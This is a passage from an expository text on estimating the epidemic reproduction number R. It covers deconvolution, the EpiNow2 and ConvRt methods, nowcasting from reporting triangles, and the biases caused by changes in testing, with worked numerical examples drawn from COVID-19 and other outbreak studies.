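Deconvolution estimates the series of infections that would produce the observed reports, given the delays. In the example, one could try to solve for it day by day. Infections before day 1 account for 806.8 of the 874.3 expected reports on day 5. The other 67.5 must come from infections on day 1. A tenth of infections take only four days to be reported, so there were 675 infections on day 1.

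This fails with real counts. A day with 874 expected reports can easily have 30 more by chance, which would raise the estimate for day 1 from 675 infections to 975. The extra 300 infections would account for 60 of the reports on day 6, leaving too few for day 2. The estimate for day 2 would then fall from 706 to 106, even if the count on day 6 were exactly as expected.

The Richardson–Lucy algorithm, which is also used to sharpen blurred images, approaches the answer gradually. It needs the reports, the delay distribution and a first guess at the infections. In each round, it calculates how many reports the current guess implies for each day, and updates the guess for day j:

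new infections on day j = old infections on day j × (1/q) × Σ dₛ × (actual reports on day j + s) / (expected reports on day j + s)

Here q is the share of reports of day j's infections that fall within the period covered by the data. For older dates q is 1, and each round multiplies the guess by an average of the ratios of actual to expected reports on the days when those infections would be reported. In the example, the first guess for day 0 could be 871, the number of reports six days later. The actual reports are on average 2.5% higher than this guess implies, so one round raises it to 893, closer to the true 1,000.

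*Reconstructing COVID-19 incidences from positive RT-PCR tests by deconvolution* shows that these rounds minimise a standard measure of the mismatch between the actual reports and those the estimated infections imply. With noisy data, a perfect match would make the estimated infections reproduce the noise, so someone has to decide when to stop. The system behind Switzerland's official estimates of R, described in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, stops when the mismatch is about what random variation would produce, or after 100 rounds. It first smooths the reports, using 21 days of data around each point.

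The Swiss team tested the system on 100 simulated series per scenario. It outperformed a fixed shift, and an error of up to two days in the mean delay had little effect on its performance. With errors of five or ten days, the confidence intervals contained the true R noticeably less often. The smoothing also made the estimates less accurate when R changed steeply. The system's estimate of R dropped below 1 four days after Austria's first lockdown and five days after Switzerland's, but because of the smoothing, the team could not rule out that the true R was already below 1 before the lockdowns.

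The delay distribution is hard to estimate. Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, estimated the delay from symptom onset to report from the CDC's public list of individual COVID-19 cases. Because more than half of the records had no onset date and nearly all cases from Texas were missing, they used one national distribution for every state and county, which they call a weakness of their work.

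Deconvolution is least stable at the end of the series, where q is small. In the example, q is 0.1 for infections four days before the last report, and the estimate for that day depends on a single day's count, most of which comes from infections on other days. When the Swiss team added simulated data one day at a time, the newest estimates of R sometimes fell outside the confidence intervals calculated later, particularly when R was rising. For Swiss cantons, the team's public dashboard left out the four newest estimates.

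### Simulating the reports

EpiNow2, the package with the Gaussian process prior from the last section, works forwards from infections to reports. The user supplies the reports and the distributions of the generation interval, the incubation period and the reporting delay. EpiNow2 then draws a possible curve of R, calculates the resulting infections with the renewal equation, spreads them over the delays and checks how well the result fits the actual reports. The check uses a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson one, as *Exploring surveillance data biases when estimating the reproduction number* explains. After thousands of draws, EpiNow2 outputs a set of plausible curves for R and for infections.

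This approach can carry uncertainty about the delays through to the estimate of R. *Evaluation and estimation of epidemic trajectories for SARS-CoV-2*, a study of Gauteng Province in South Africa, gives this advantage as a reason for using EpiNow2. The user can also adapt the delays to local conditions. *Real-time estimation of the effective reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2 in Aotearoa* did this for New Zealand's Delta outbreak, using the health ministry's records of individual cases.

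EpiNow2 avoids the large swings of day-by-day solving, but it can't restore information that the delays have removed. Many different curves of R lead to almost the same reports, and the prior determines which of them are plausible. A wrong delay distribution still puts changes on the wrong dates. The start of the series is also less reliable, because EpiNow2 has to estimate the infections before the first reported case. The version described in *Exploring surveillance data biases* used the first week of cases both to make that estimate and to fit the model.

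EpiNow2 is also slow. In *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026) report that fitting it to a single simulated series took between 36 minutes and more than two hours. The calculation often failed to converge, and for two series with sudden jumps in R they had to replace the Gaussian process with a random walk. They were comparing EpiNow2 with their own method, ConvRt, but they gave it more computing time than its default settings use.

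### Why the last days stay uncertain

Even if every report arrived on time and no count was ever revised, the latest values of R would still be uncertain, because most people infected in the last few days would not yet have been tested or admitted to hospital. For influenza, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the delay from infection to hospital report has a mean of 5.7 days and a standard deviation of 2.3. If the delay follows a gamma distribution, about a tenth of the infections that will lead to a report have done so after three days, and a little over 40% after five. The estimate for the last few days therefore has to come mostly from something other than the data, which in EpiNow2 is the prior.

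ConvRt uses penalties instead. It first deconvolves the reports into a smooth curve of infections. It then treats those infections as known and fits a curve of R to the reports, penalising bends. Each step is an ordinary regression problem that a computer solves in seconds.

Goldwasser and colleagues adapted two further rules from Jahja and colleagues to control the end of the curve. The first makes the curve end in a straight line, and the second makes that line flatter by adding a penalty on day-to-day changes in R. The penalty's weight is one divided by the share of infections that have had time to appear in the reports, so a change in R is penalised ten times as heavily when only a tenth have appeared as when nearly all have. ConvRt sets the penalty's overall strength by repeating the fit for each of the last seven days and choosing the strength that would have best predicted the next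 day's reports.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated influenza seasons. The table gives the average distance between the estimates and the true R, first for fits to the whole season and then for the last seven days of 18 weekly fits:

| Simulated season | ConvRt | EpiNow2 | EpiEstim, with reports treated as infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable R, whole season | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.074 |
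| Variable R, last seven days | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| Smooth R, whole season | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.035 |
| Smooth R, last seven days | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.037 |
| Time per weekly fit | 2 to 3 seconds | 20 to 21 minutes | under 0.1 seconds |

ConvRt and EpiNow2 are about equally accurate, so the main difference is speed. ConvRt's errors are four to five times larger in the last seven days than over the whole season, even though the simulated counts were complete. Real counts are often incomplete at first, which would probably widen the gap. Both methods also used the correct delay distribution, which nobody has in a real outbreak.

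On four other simulated series, fitted only in retrospect, ConvRt's error was 15% to 68% lower than EpiNow2's. The paper claims a reduction of at least 20% on five of the six series, but its results show this for only three. Each scenario had only one simulation, because EpiNow2 was too slow and unreliable to run many times, so small differences may be due to chance.

ConvRt does worst when R jumps, as in the lockdown example. It smooths out the jump, and its intervals miss the true value there. Supplying the date of the jump made the error 3 to 13 times smaller, but this requires knowing when transmission changed, which is often what an analyst wants to find out.

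The penalties also make the usual confidence intervals misleading near the end, because those intervals account for random noise but not for the bias towards a flat line. In the simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true R only 51% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues instead set the width of their intervals by how much ConvRt's past estimates changed once more data came in. These intervals came much closer to their stated coverage than the usual ones did, and closer than EpiNow2's.

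The American influenza season of 2023/24 shows how much the choice of penalty can matter. The later fit to the whole season put R at about 0.9 on 31 December. In real time, ConvRt had estimated 1.0 and EpiNow2 1.1. When Goldwasser and colleagues reran ConvRt for that date with a weak penalty on the last days, R fell steeply, and with a strong penalty it barely fell. The choice mattered much less for 28 January. When the whole curve was smoothed enough, every penalty strength gave a flat R just below one.

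## Completing the most recent counts

When a health agency counts cases by date of symptom onset, right truncation makes the most recent days' counts too low, because some reports have yet to arrive. A nowcast is an estimate of what those counts will be once all reports are in.

### The reporting triangle

Suppose that 100 people fall ill every day. The agency hears about 30 of them on the same day, and about 60, 80, 95 and 100 in total after one, two, three and four days. On Friday evening, its records for the week look like this:

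| Day of onset | Same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | 4 days later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Tuesday | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 | | 95 |
| Wednesday | 30 | 30 | 20 | | | 80 |
| Thursday | 30 | 30 | | | | 60 |
| Friday | 30 | | | | | 30 |

This is called a reporting triangle because of its shape. The totals drop from 100 to 30 although the epidemic is level. With the generation interval from the first section, Λ for Friday is 88.5, so the estimated R is 30/88.5, or 0.34, when the true value is 1.

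If the agency knows what share of cases it usually has after each delay, it can divide by that share:

| Day of onset | Reports so far | Share complete | Completed count | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 100% | 100 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 95 | 95% | 100 | 2 |
| Wednesday | 80 | 80% | 100 | 5 |
| Thursday | 60 | 60% | 100 | 8 |
| Friday | 30 | 30% | 100 | 15 |

The correction removes the false decline, but Friday's figure is much less certain than Monday's. If each of 100 people has a 30% chance of a same-day report, the number of such reports has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6. Dividing by 0.3 gives a standard deviation of about 15 for the estimated total. With 25 reports instead of 30, Friday's estimate would have been 83, and with 35 it would have been 117.

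The uncertainty about R is larger still, because the number of people who fall ill also varies by chance. With 100 expected cases, this variation has a standard deviation of 10, which brings the combined standard deviation to 18. If an analyst enters the completed 100 into EpiEstim as an ordinary count, the calculation includes only the 10, so the interval for a one-day window is little more than half as wide as it should be. The problem is smaller in a seven-day window, because most of the days are nearly complete. The total of 700 has a standard deviation of 32, and EpiEstim would use 26.

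The agency could avoid incomplete counts by counting cases by the day it receives the report. On Friday it received 30 reports of cases with onset on Friday, 30 for Thursday, 20 for Wednesday, 15 for Tuesday and 5 for Monday, so Friday's count would be 100 and would not change later. But those cases have onset dates spread over five days, and to estimate when people were infected, an analyst would have to work back through the whole delay from infection to report. With counts by onset date, the analyst has to work back only through the incubation period.

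Another option is to ignore the latest days. For this reason, Italy's official estimates of R during the COVID-19 pandemic were for 14 days before publication. In the example, ignoring four days would be enough, but real delays often have long tails. *Estimating the effective reproduction number in real-time for a single timeseries*, a tutorial for the nowcasting package epinowcast, uses German data on COVID-19 hospitalisations by date of positive test. The count for 1 May 2021 was 234 that day, 352 a day later and 507 after four days. By 30 May it had reached 868.

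### Multipliers from older days

The obvious source for the shares is the older rows of the triangle. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that have happened but haven't led to a claim yet. *Nowcast-It* (2025), a toolbox for outbreak data, uses a method that actuaries developed for this purpose in the 1980s, a form of what they call the chain ladder.

In the example, four days (Monday to Thursday) have totals for both the day of onset and the day after. Those totals sum to 120 and 240 reports, so the first factor is 2. Between one and two days after onset, the combined total for Monday to Wednesday grew from 180 to 240, a factor of 1.33. The next two factors are 1.19, calculated from Monday and Tuesday, and 1.05, calculated from Monday alone. Multiplying Friday's 30 reports by all four factors gives an estimated total of 100.

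Each factor compares two known totals for the same days, so the reports still missing for Friday can't distort it. *Nowcast-It* does the same calculation with what it calls reverse-time hazards. The hazard for a one-day delay is the share of cases that took exactly one day among those reported within one day, here 120 out of 240. One minus the hazard is the share that the agency already had a day earlier, and multiplying these shares along the row gives the 30% for Friday.

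The method needs no prior and runs instantly, but it multiplies the newest count by a large factor, so the result is sensitive to anything unusual about that day. In the German data, the count for 1 May eventually grew to 3.7 times its same-day value. Multiplying the 20 hospitalisations known on 1 July for that day by 3.7 gives 74, but the count a month later was 57. Part of the difference may be because 1 May was a Saturday and 1 July a Thursday. If an office is closed and there are no same-day reports, the completed count is zero whatever the multiplier.

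### Why delays look too short during growth

When an epidemic is growing, the distribution of delays among all cases reported so far overrepresents short delays. Someone who fell ill yesterday can be included only if their report took a day or less, and such recent cases make up much of the data.

Suppose the same agency faces an epidemic in which cases grow by 20% a day. People whose reports took four days fell ill when there were about half as many daily cases as on the day their reports arrived. Of all the cases on the list, 37.5% therefore have a same-day report, instead of 30%, and the mean delay appears to be 1.1 days instead of 1.35. If the agency divides today's count by 0.375, it gets only 80% of the true number. The epidemic then appears to be growing more slowly than it is, and this error is most harmful while cases are rising.

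*Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by simulating two epidemics 50 times each. In the first, R started at 2 and later fell to 0.8. In the second, it rose from 1 to 1.4 before falling to 0.8. Two percent of infections led to a hospital report. The delay from symptoms to report averaged 9 days with a standard deviation of 8, so about half of the reports took longer than a week. Reporting also slowed at weekends and changed speed at random over the months.

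One method Lison and colleagues tested used cases by date of report and took its delays from the list without correcting for truncation. Its recent estimates of R in the first epidemic were much too low, and its disadvantage was still pronounced two weeks later. The bias was smaller in the second epidemic, where truncation had less effect. But the method detected changes in R late because the delay from infection to report was long.

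The chain ladder avoids the bias by comparing only totals that are both known. Models of the delay can avoid it by accounting for which delays the agency could have observed. On Friday, every Thursday case on the list must have been reported on Thursday or Friday. The probability that such a case was reported on the same day is therefore 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the model has to use 0.5 instead of 0.3.

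Neither approach helps with delays longer than the outbreak itself. Three weeks into an epidemic, no report that takes four weeks has arrived yet. When Lison and colleagues applied their methods to Swiss hospital data, even those that corrected for truncation gave counts that were too low early in the first wave. They suspect that the methods underestimated the delays because few hospitalisations were available.

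### Modelling the delays

A Bayesian model can estimate the case numbers and the delays together. epinowcast's *Model definition and implementation* describes one in which each day has an expected final count, and a set of probabilities spreads this count over the possible delays. By default, the logarithm of the expected count follows a random walk from day to day. The predicted value for an empty cell in the triangle is the expected count for its row times the probability of its delay. Adding these predictions to the reports already received gives the nowcast.

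The model uses the probability that a report arrives on a given day if it hasn't arrived before. In the example, this probability is 0.30 on the day of onset. Of the 70 reports still missing, 30 arrive the next day, so the probability is 0.43. It is 0.50 two days after onset, 0.75 after three days, and 1 after four, when all remaining reports arrive.

This makes it easy to include weekends. A closed office delays every outstanding report, no matter when the person fell ill, so the model can lower the probability of reporting on that date for all of them. Reports that don't arrive on Sunday can still arrive on Monday. In the simulations by Lison and colleagues, the odds of reporting were 80% lower on Sundays. For a same-day probability of 0.30, the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Cutting them by 80% leaves odds of 0.086, or a probability of 0.08. If 100 people fell ill on a Sunday, an agency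 would receive about 8 reports that day. If it divided them by 0.30, it would estimate that only 27 people had fallen ill.

epinowcast can also let the probabilities depend on the date of onset, for example to describe an agency that becomes faster over several weeks. It allows different delays for different age groups, and the groups can share information so that a small group doesn't depend entirely on its own few cases.

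A simpler kind of model treats each cell of the triangle as a separate count in a regression. The logarithm of the expected count in a cell is the sum of a term for the day of onset and a term for the delay. Ordinary statistical software can fit this model. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution and each day and each delay has its own term, the model gives the same estimates as the chain ladder. Analysts often use a negative binomial distribution instead, which allows for extra variation, such as when a hospital sends a week's reports at once. They can also replace the separate terms with a smooth surface over onset dates and delays, so that the estimate for each day also uses counts from neighbouring days.

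The regression wrongly treats the cells as independent of each other. If more reports than usual arrive on the same day, fewer are left to arrive later, but the regression does not account for this. According to epinowcast's documentation, this limitation can make complex reporting patterns difficult to describe.

### When reporting slows down

All these methods use past reporting delays to complete recent counts. Suppose laboratories get busy and the share of same-day reports in the example falls from 30% to 20% without anyone noticing. The agency receives 20 reports on Friday, divides them by 0.3 and gets 67 cases instead of the true 100. If the earlier days have been completed correctly, R for Friday appears to be 0.67. If the share instead rises to 40%, the agency receives 40 reports, and the same calculation gives 133 cases and an R of 1.33.

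On Friday, nobody can tell whether the 20 same-day reports came from 100 cases with slow reporting or 67 cases with normal reporting. The first clue comes the next day. If the late reports have caught up by then, Friday's total triples from 20 to 60 instead of doubling as usual. But if same-day reporting stays slow and the agency keeps dividing by 0.3, its count for Saturday will also be too low. The newest figure then shows a drop every day, and the agency has to revise it upward each time. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a good reason to check the delays.

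*Nowcast-It* deals with changing delays by calculating its multipliers from recent weeks only. Its main example is weekly data from the 2018 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where reporting patterns changed as the conflict escalated. The user tries several windows, such as the last 3, 6 or 8 weeks, and compares the completed counts with the numbers known eight weeks later. A short window adapts faster but contains fewer cases, so its multipliers are noisier. Even a short window can't respond to a change that began this week.

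*A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* simulates the opposite change, from slow to fast reporting. The mean delay was 12 days for the first 50 days of an Ebola-like outbreak, then dropped to 5. When the model assumed the same delays throughout, it estimated a mixture of the two. It therefore overestimated how many cases were still unreported at day 90, which made its estimates of the recent counts and, to a lesser degree, R too high. Letting the delays change every 30 days brought the recent counts close to the true ones, even though the date of the change wasn't an input to the model. Shorter periods contained too little data to estimate the delays reliably.

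### Completing and estimating in one step

Analysts have made most nowcasts of R in stages, first completing the counts and then passing them to a separate program that estimates R. To carry over the uncertainty in the completed counts, they have to run the second program many times, on different plausible versions of those counts. Lison and colleagues used 50 versions in their comparison. Analysts who use a single version to save time get intervals that are too narrow.

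The stages can also rest on contradictory assumptions. When few reports are in, the completed count depends heavily on what the first model assumes about how cases develop. A common choice is a random walk with no trend, which predicts that cases will stay at their latest level. The second program then estimates an R of one, because that is the value at which cases stay level.

If cases grow by 10% a day, R is 1.31 with the generation interval from the first section. If the first model levels off the counts for the last five days because it has hardly any data for them, the estimated R falls to 1.19 on the first of these days, 1.04 on the third and 1.00 on the fifth. Assuming a constant R in the second program doesn't correct the error, because the program treats the levelled counts as data.

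Lison and colleagues saw this bias in their simulations, where estimates made in stages drifted towards 1 near the present. The estimates were therefore too low while the epidemic grew and too high while it shrank. Using EpiEstim for the second stage produced the same bias, with narrower intervals and more erratic estimates. A first stage that allowed for trends reduced the bias considerably but did not eliminate it.

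Their alternative is a single model that works forwards from R to reports, as EpiNow2 does, but also estimates the reporting delays from the triangle. It fills in missing reports with the cases that the current R would produce, without a separate assumption about how case numbers develop. In the simulations, this model generally gave the best estimates of R. It did worst at the peak, when R had just dropped from 2 to 0.8 and the model was still using the old value. Two weeks later, the staged and joint estimates of case numbers differed little.

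For the last few days, the staged approach extrapolates the number of cases and the joint approach extrapolates R. The joint model's assumption is better while an epidemic keeps growing or shrinking steadily, but neither approach can detect a change in direction before there are reports of it. For the Swiss hospital data, Lison and colleagues found that estimates of R for the most recent week depended largely on the smoothing assumption. When they used cases by date of report, the same was true of estimates for the last two weeks or more.

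### Learning from revisions

*A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* describes another joint method, which uses old versions of the case data. Many agencies overwrite yesterday's table with today's. If someone keeps the old tables, comparing them shows how quickly cases are reported, even without a list of individual patients.

In the example, the agency knew about 30 of Thursday's cases on Thursday and 60 by Friday. If there were 100 in total, the agency was still missing 70 on Thursday evening and learned of 30 of these the next day. The method calculates the probability of such a revision for every possible total and delay distribution.

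It then repeats three steps. First, it draws a plausible value of R from the same gamma distribution that EpiEstim uses, using provisional case counts. Second, it draws new case counts using that R and provisional delays. A candidate count is more probable if it fits the revisions and the number of cases that followed, and if earlier cases would have led to about that many infections. Third, it uses the new counts to draw new delays. After many rounds, the draws show which combinations of counts, delays and R are plausible.

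In a simulated outbreak with COVID-like transmission and a mean reporting delay of 10 days, the method's estimates of R were similar to those from complete data, with wider intervals for the most recent period. Estimates from the uncorrected counts were too low at every date tested.

Missing reports also matter for declaring an outbreak over. In a simulated Ebola outbreak that was dying out, the data showed no cases for the last week. Projections from the complete counts gave a 71% chance that there would be no cases 50 days later. Projections from the uncorrected counts gave 86%, even with the correct R. The new method gave 67%, because it allowed for cases that hadn't been reported yet and for uncertainty about R.

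The results with real data were more mixed. For dengue in Puerto Rico, the method improved on the raw counts at all eight dates tested, but its case estimates were too high during periods of growth. The researchers suspect that R was changing during periods when they had assumed it was constant. For a measles outbreak in the Netherlands in 2013 and 2014, the estimates of R were better than the uncorrected ones on all six dates. However, the intervals sometimes missed the values calculated later from complete data, probably because reports arrived in batches. The method assumes that each case is reported independently, so it treats a large batch as stronger evidence than it is.

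### Cases without an onset date

A reporting triangle requires two dates for every case, and the date of onset is often missing. In the Swiss data, it was missing for 33% of 25,831 hospitalisations. Leaving these cases out is harmless only if their share stays constant. If 100 people fall ill every day and the share with a known date drops from 80% to 60%, the usable count falls by a quarter, which looks like a decline in transmission.

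An analyst can fill in missing onset dates by subtracting a random delay from the report date, but the right delays for this differ from those for completing counts. In the epidemic growing by 20% a day, 30% of the people who fall ill today will be reported today, and this is the percentage to use for completing today's count. But 37.5% of the cases reported today fell ill today, because more people fell ill today than on any earlier day. This second percentage is the right one for guessing the onset date of a case that has just been reported. It changes with the growth rate, so the analyst has to re-estimate it as the epidemic develops.

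Lison and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data in which between 20% and 60% of onset dates were missing. They compared them with a joint model that estimates the probability of a missing date and calculates how many undated reports to expect each day. The version that ignored the difference between the two percentages underestimated the peak in cases. The version that accounted for it removed this bias, but its intervals were too narrow because it filled in each missing date only once and then treated it as known. The joint model gave the best case counts one and two weeks after the event.

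The choice of method made little difference to the estimates of R. Lison and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about missing onset dates was probably small compared with uncertainty about reporting delays and transmission. But all three methods assume that cases without an onset date take as long to report as the others. The estimates could be biased if overworked hospitals both report late and leave the date blank, or if staff add dates later, so that recent cases lack them more often.

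### Eighteen months of Italian data

Bizzotto, Guzzetta and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing situational awareness through nowcasting of the reproduction number*, tested how much a simple correction would have helped during a real epidemic. They took the Italian COVID-19 data as they stood on each of 551 days between June 2020 and December 2021. For each day, they used slightly older dates, whose counts had settled, to estimate what share of recent cases had been reported so far. They divided the recent counts by these shares, as in the example, and calculated R with and without the correction. They then compared both results with the R calculated from the data available in April 2023.

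It typically took six days from symptom onset until half of the cases were in the database, and 13 days until 90% were. The correction made the estimates more accurate at every level of completeness:

| Share of cases already reported | Typical age of the estimate | Median error in R, uncorrected | Median error in R, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 days | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| 70% | 8 days | 0.116 | 0.032 |
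| 10% | 3 days | not given | 0.115 |

A corrected estimate of R for eight days ago was therefore more accurate than an uncorrected one for 13 days ago. The corrected estimate for three days ago was still often wrong by more than 0.1, so an epidemic with an R of 1.1 could appear to be shrinking.

Bizzotto and colleagues also identified five periods of more than 15 days in which R was above one, and counted how many days passed before each estimate showed it:

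| Start of the period | Uncorrected, 90% reported | Corrected, 90% reported | Corrected, 70% reported | Corrected, 50% reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2020 | 23 | 20 | 17 | 27 |
| 22 December 2020 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 6 days before the start |
| 3 February 2021 | 30 | 14 | 7 | 4 days before the start |
| 1 July 2021 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| 15 October 2021 | 13 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

With 70% of cases reported, the corrected estimate showed growth 6 to 23 days earlier than the uncorrected estimate did with 90% reported. The period of growth around Christmas 2020 lasted only 16 days, and the uncorrected estimate at 90% showed it the day after it ended. The uncorrected estimate at 70% missed it altogether.

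In the two detections before the start of growth, the estimate was above one for dates on which R, according to the later data, was still below one. The researchers describe these detections as early warnings, but they were errors that happened to come shortly before real growth. The same estimate also falsely indicated growth from 2 July to 13 August 2020, and it was slower than the uncorrected estimate to show the large autumn wave that followed.

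The errors in this study measure only the effect of incomplete data. The April 2023 values come from the same calculation with the same generation interval, so a mistake in the interval would affect both sides of the comparison equally. The researchers also left out the first wave, when the regions collected data in different ways and the share of infections they detected was changing rapidly.

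## When testing changes

A nowcast accounts for late reports, but most infections may never be reported. By 18 April 2020 the United States had 721,245 confirmed COVID-19 cases. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimates that there had been about 6.5 million infections by then, or nine for every confirmed case, with a plausible range of 3 to 20. It attributes 86% of the difference to incomplete testing and the rest to inaccurate tests. An agency that finds only one infection in nine can still estimate R if that fraction stays constant.

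### A constant fraction

If the agency records the same fraction ρ of infections every day, ρ cancels out of R, as the first section mentioned:

estimated R = (ρ × infections) / (ρ × Λ) = infections / Λ = R.

The agency doesn't need to know ρ, but a low ρ makes the estimate noisier. In the earlier EpiEstim example with 1,200 cases, finding only a tenth of them would widen the 95% interval from 1.13–1.27 to 1.00–1.43.

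### A fraction that drifts

Now suppose that ρ grows at a rate of a per day. If everyone infects others after exactly T_g days, the estimated R is today's reports divided by those of T_g days ago. Over that time, infections have multiplied by R and the fraction detected by exp(a·T_g), so

estimated R = R × exp(a·T_g).

If the detection rate doubles in 14 days, its daily growth rate, a, is 0.0495. With a generation interval of five days, this inflates the estimate of R by a factor of exp(0.248), or 1.28, so a true R of 0.85 appears to be 1.09. Reported cases double about every six weeks even though infections are halving about every three weeks.

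If infections grow steadily at rate k and detection grows at rate a, reports grow at rate k + a. With a variable generation interval, the formula from the first section then gives 1/M(−k − a) instead of 1/M(−k). This estimate is above one whenever k + a is positive, which in a shrinking epidemic means whenever detection grows faster than infections fall. Changing detection can therefore move the estimate across one, which a wrong generation interval can't do during steady growth.

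When the share of infections detected falls, the estimated R is too low. If laboratories can confirm at most 500 cases a day and the epidemic grows past that limit, reported cases stay at 500 a day and the estimated R settles at one, even if the true R is 1.5.

### A sudden jump

When detection changes once and then stays at its new level, the error is temporary. Suppose there are 1,000 infections a day and R is one. On day 1, a new testing site raises the share of infections detected from 10% to 20%. With the generation interval from the first section, whose mean is 2.9 days, and no random noise, the estimates are:

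| Day | Reports | Λ from reports | Estimated R, one-day window | Estimated R, seven-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 200 | 110 | 1.82 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 200 | 140 | 1.43 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 200 | 170 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 200 | 190 | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
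| 12 | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At first, Λ is still calculated from days with low detection. As days with high detection replace them, most of the false spike disappears within about one generation interval. The seven-day window lowers the peak from 2.00 to 1.34, but the estimate stays above one for 11 days instead of five, so an agency that waits a week to see whether the rise lasts would still see an estimate above one.

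Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*, simulated gradual and sudden increases in detection in a population of one million. When the share of infections detected rose steadily from 5% to 15% over 40 days, the estimates of R were slightly too high. When the share rose by the same amount overnight, the estimates were temporarily up to twice the true value.

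Whether the error is "slight" depends on the value of R. If detection triples in 40 days, it grows by an average of 2.7% a day, which raises the estimate of R by about 20% with the study's mean generation interval of 6.5 days. In the simulations, R started near 3 and later fell to about 1. A 20% overestimate doesn't change the conclusion when R is 3, but it turns an R of 0.9 into an estimate of about 1.1, so a shrinking epidemic appears to be growing. Pitzer and colleagues also estimated the case reproduction number, which depends on later cases, so a jump in testing can raise their estimates for people infected before the jump.

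### Clues from the tests

An agency that also records negative results can calculate test positivity, the percentage of tests that are positive. Positivity could help correct for changes in testing, but how to interpret it depends on the results of the additional tests.

Suppose the number of tests doubles while infections stay level. In Pitzer and colleagues' simulations of growing test capacity, the extra tests go to people who have similar symptoms but a different illness. Cases stay the same, positivity halves, and the estimate of R from cases is correct. If the extra tests instead find cases at the same rate as earlier tests, cases double and positivity stays the same. R then has to be estimated from positivity, because estimates from case counts would show a false spike.

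The true R is probably between the estimate from case counts and the estimate from test positivity. Suppose R is 1, the number of tests doubles every 14 days, and the share of infections detected grows at half that rate. With a five-day generation interval, case counts give an estimate of 1.13 and positivity gives 0.88. The true value stays between the two as long as extra tests find more cases, but less than proportionally more.

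Positivity also changes with the rules about who can get a test. In *Semi-parametric modeling of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in Orange County, California*, Bayer, Fintzi and colleagues (2020) model the odds of a positive test as a multiple of the odds that a random resident became infectious that week. The multiple is one if tests go to random residents, and higher if they go mainly to people with symptoms. If 1% of residents become infectious in a week and the multiple is 20, positivity is 17%. If the county then lets anyone book a test and the multiple falls to 10, positivity drops to 9% even though infections haven't changed.

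Rules on who could be tested changed repeatedly in the United States. According to *Characterization of test positivity among patients with coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, many states initially tested only travellers and close contacts of known cases. Later, some health departments that were short of supplies restricted testing based on symptoms, contact with a case or risk.

Pitzer and colleagues applied their method to American data up to mid-April 2020. The national share of tests that were positive fell from 20–25% in early March to about 15% in mid-March, which they attribute to growing test capacity. The share then rose gradually. They could not tell whether states were detecting a larger share of infections or had run short of tests and were giving priority to people more likely to be infected. If detection was improving, the latest estimates of R were too high. Those estimates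 were below one in 24 of the 50 states and the District of Columbia on 5 April, and close to one in several others.

The records of negative tests were also unreliable. California reported a more than eightfold increase in negative tests on 13 March and a fourfold increase on 4 April, without a matching increase in confirmed cases. Some problems also don't show up in positivity. When the simulated reporting delay doubled overnight, the estimate of R was wrong while positivity stayed roughly constant.

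### Models that include the number of tests

Goldstein, Wakefield and Minin (2022), in *Incorporating testing volume into estimation of effective reproduction number dynamics*, built the proportional assumption into a model of R:

expected cases = c × tests × recent infections.

The constant c converts the number of tests into a detection rate, so the rate doubles when the number of tests doubles. The model also works when recent counts are incomplete, if positive and negative results arrive equally fast, because it depends on their ratio.

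The researchers simulated 100 epidemics for each of three scenarios, one with roughly stable testing and two with increasing testing. In one example epidemic from each scenario, EpiEstim's 95% intervals contained 6 to 9 of the 16 true weekly values of R. The intervals from a model that allowed for unobserved infections but ignored the number of tests contained 11 to 16, and those from the new model contained all 16 each time.

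Changes in testing explain only part of this gap. EpiEstim also did badly when testing was stable, because it treats noisy case counts as complete counts of infections. Comparing the new model with the one that ignored tests is more informative. Across the simulations, the intervals from the model that ignored tests usually contained the true R when testing was stable, but did so less often when testing increased. But the simulations generated cases in proportion to tests, so the study shows how well the new model works when its main assumption is true.

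In each of 15 California counties, the new model's central estimate of the reproduction number fell below one earlier in autumn 2021 than the estimate from the model without tests. Nobody knows when the true number did. The new model would fail if, for example, officials told people with symptoms at the peak of a wave to stay home without getting tested. Tests could then increase while cases fell, and the model would estimate a steep decline in infections.

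### Data that depend less on testing

Other data avoid some of these problems, but each requires something else to stay constant:

| Data | Delay after infection | Assumption | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positivity | Incubation, then the wait for a test and its result | The people tested have the same relative risk of infection as before | Changes in who can get a test or wants one |
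| Hospital admissions | About 10 days | A constant share of infections leads to admission | New variants, immunity, changes in patients' ages |
| Deaths | About three weeks | A constant share of infections is fatal | The same, plus better treatment |
| Random infection surveys | Several days of fieldwork, and people can test positive for weeks | Participants resemble the population | Few positive results, refusals |
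| Antibody surveys | Usually one to three weeks after symptoms start | Participants resemble the population, and antibodies last | Results combine all past infections |
| Viral loads | Short, but the loads reflect several weeks of infections | Random sampling and a known course of viral load | Samples mostly from severe cases |
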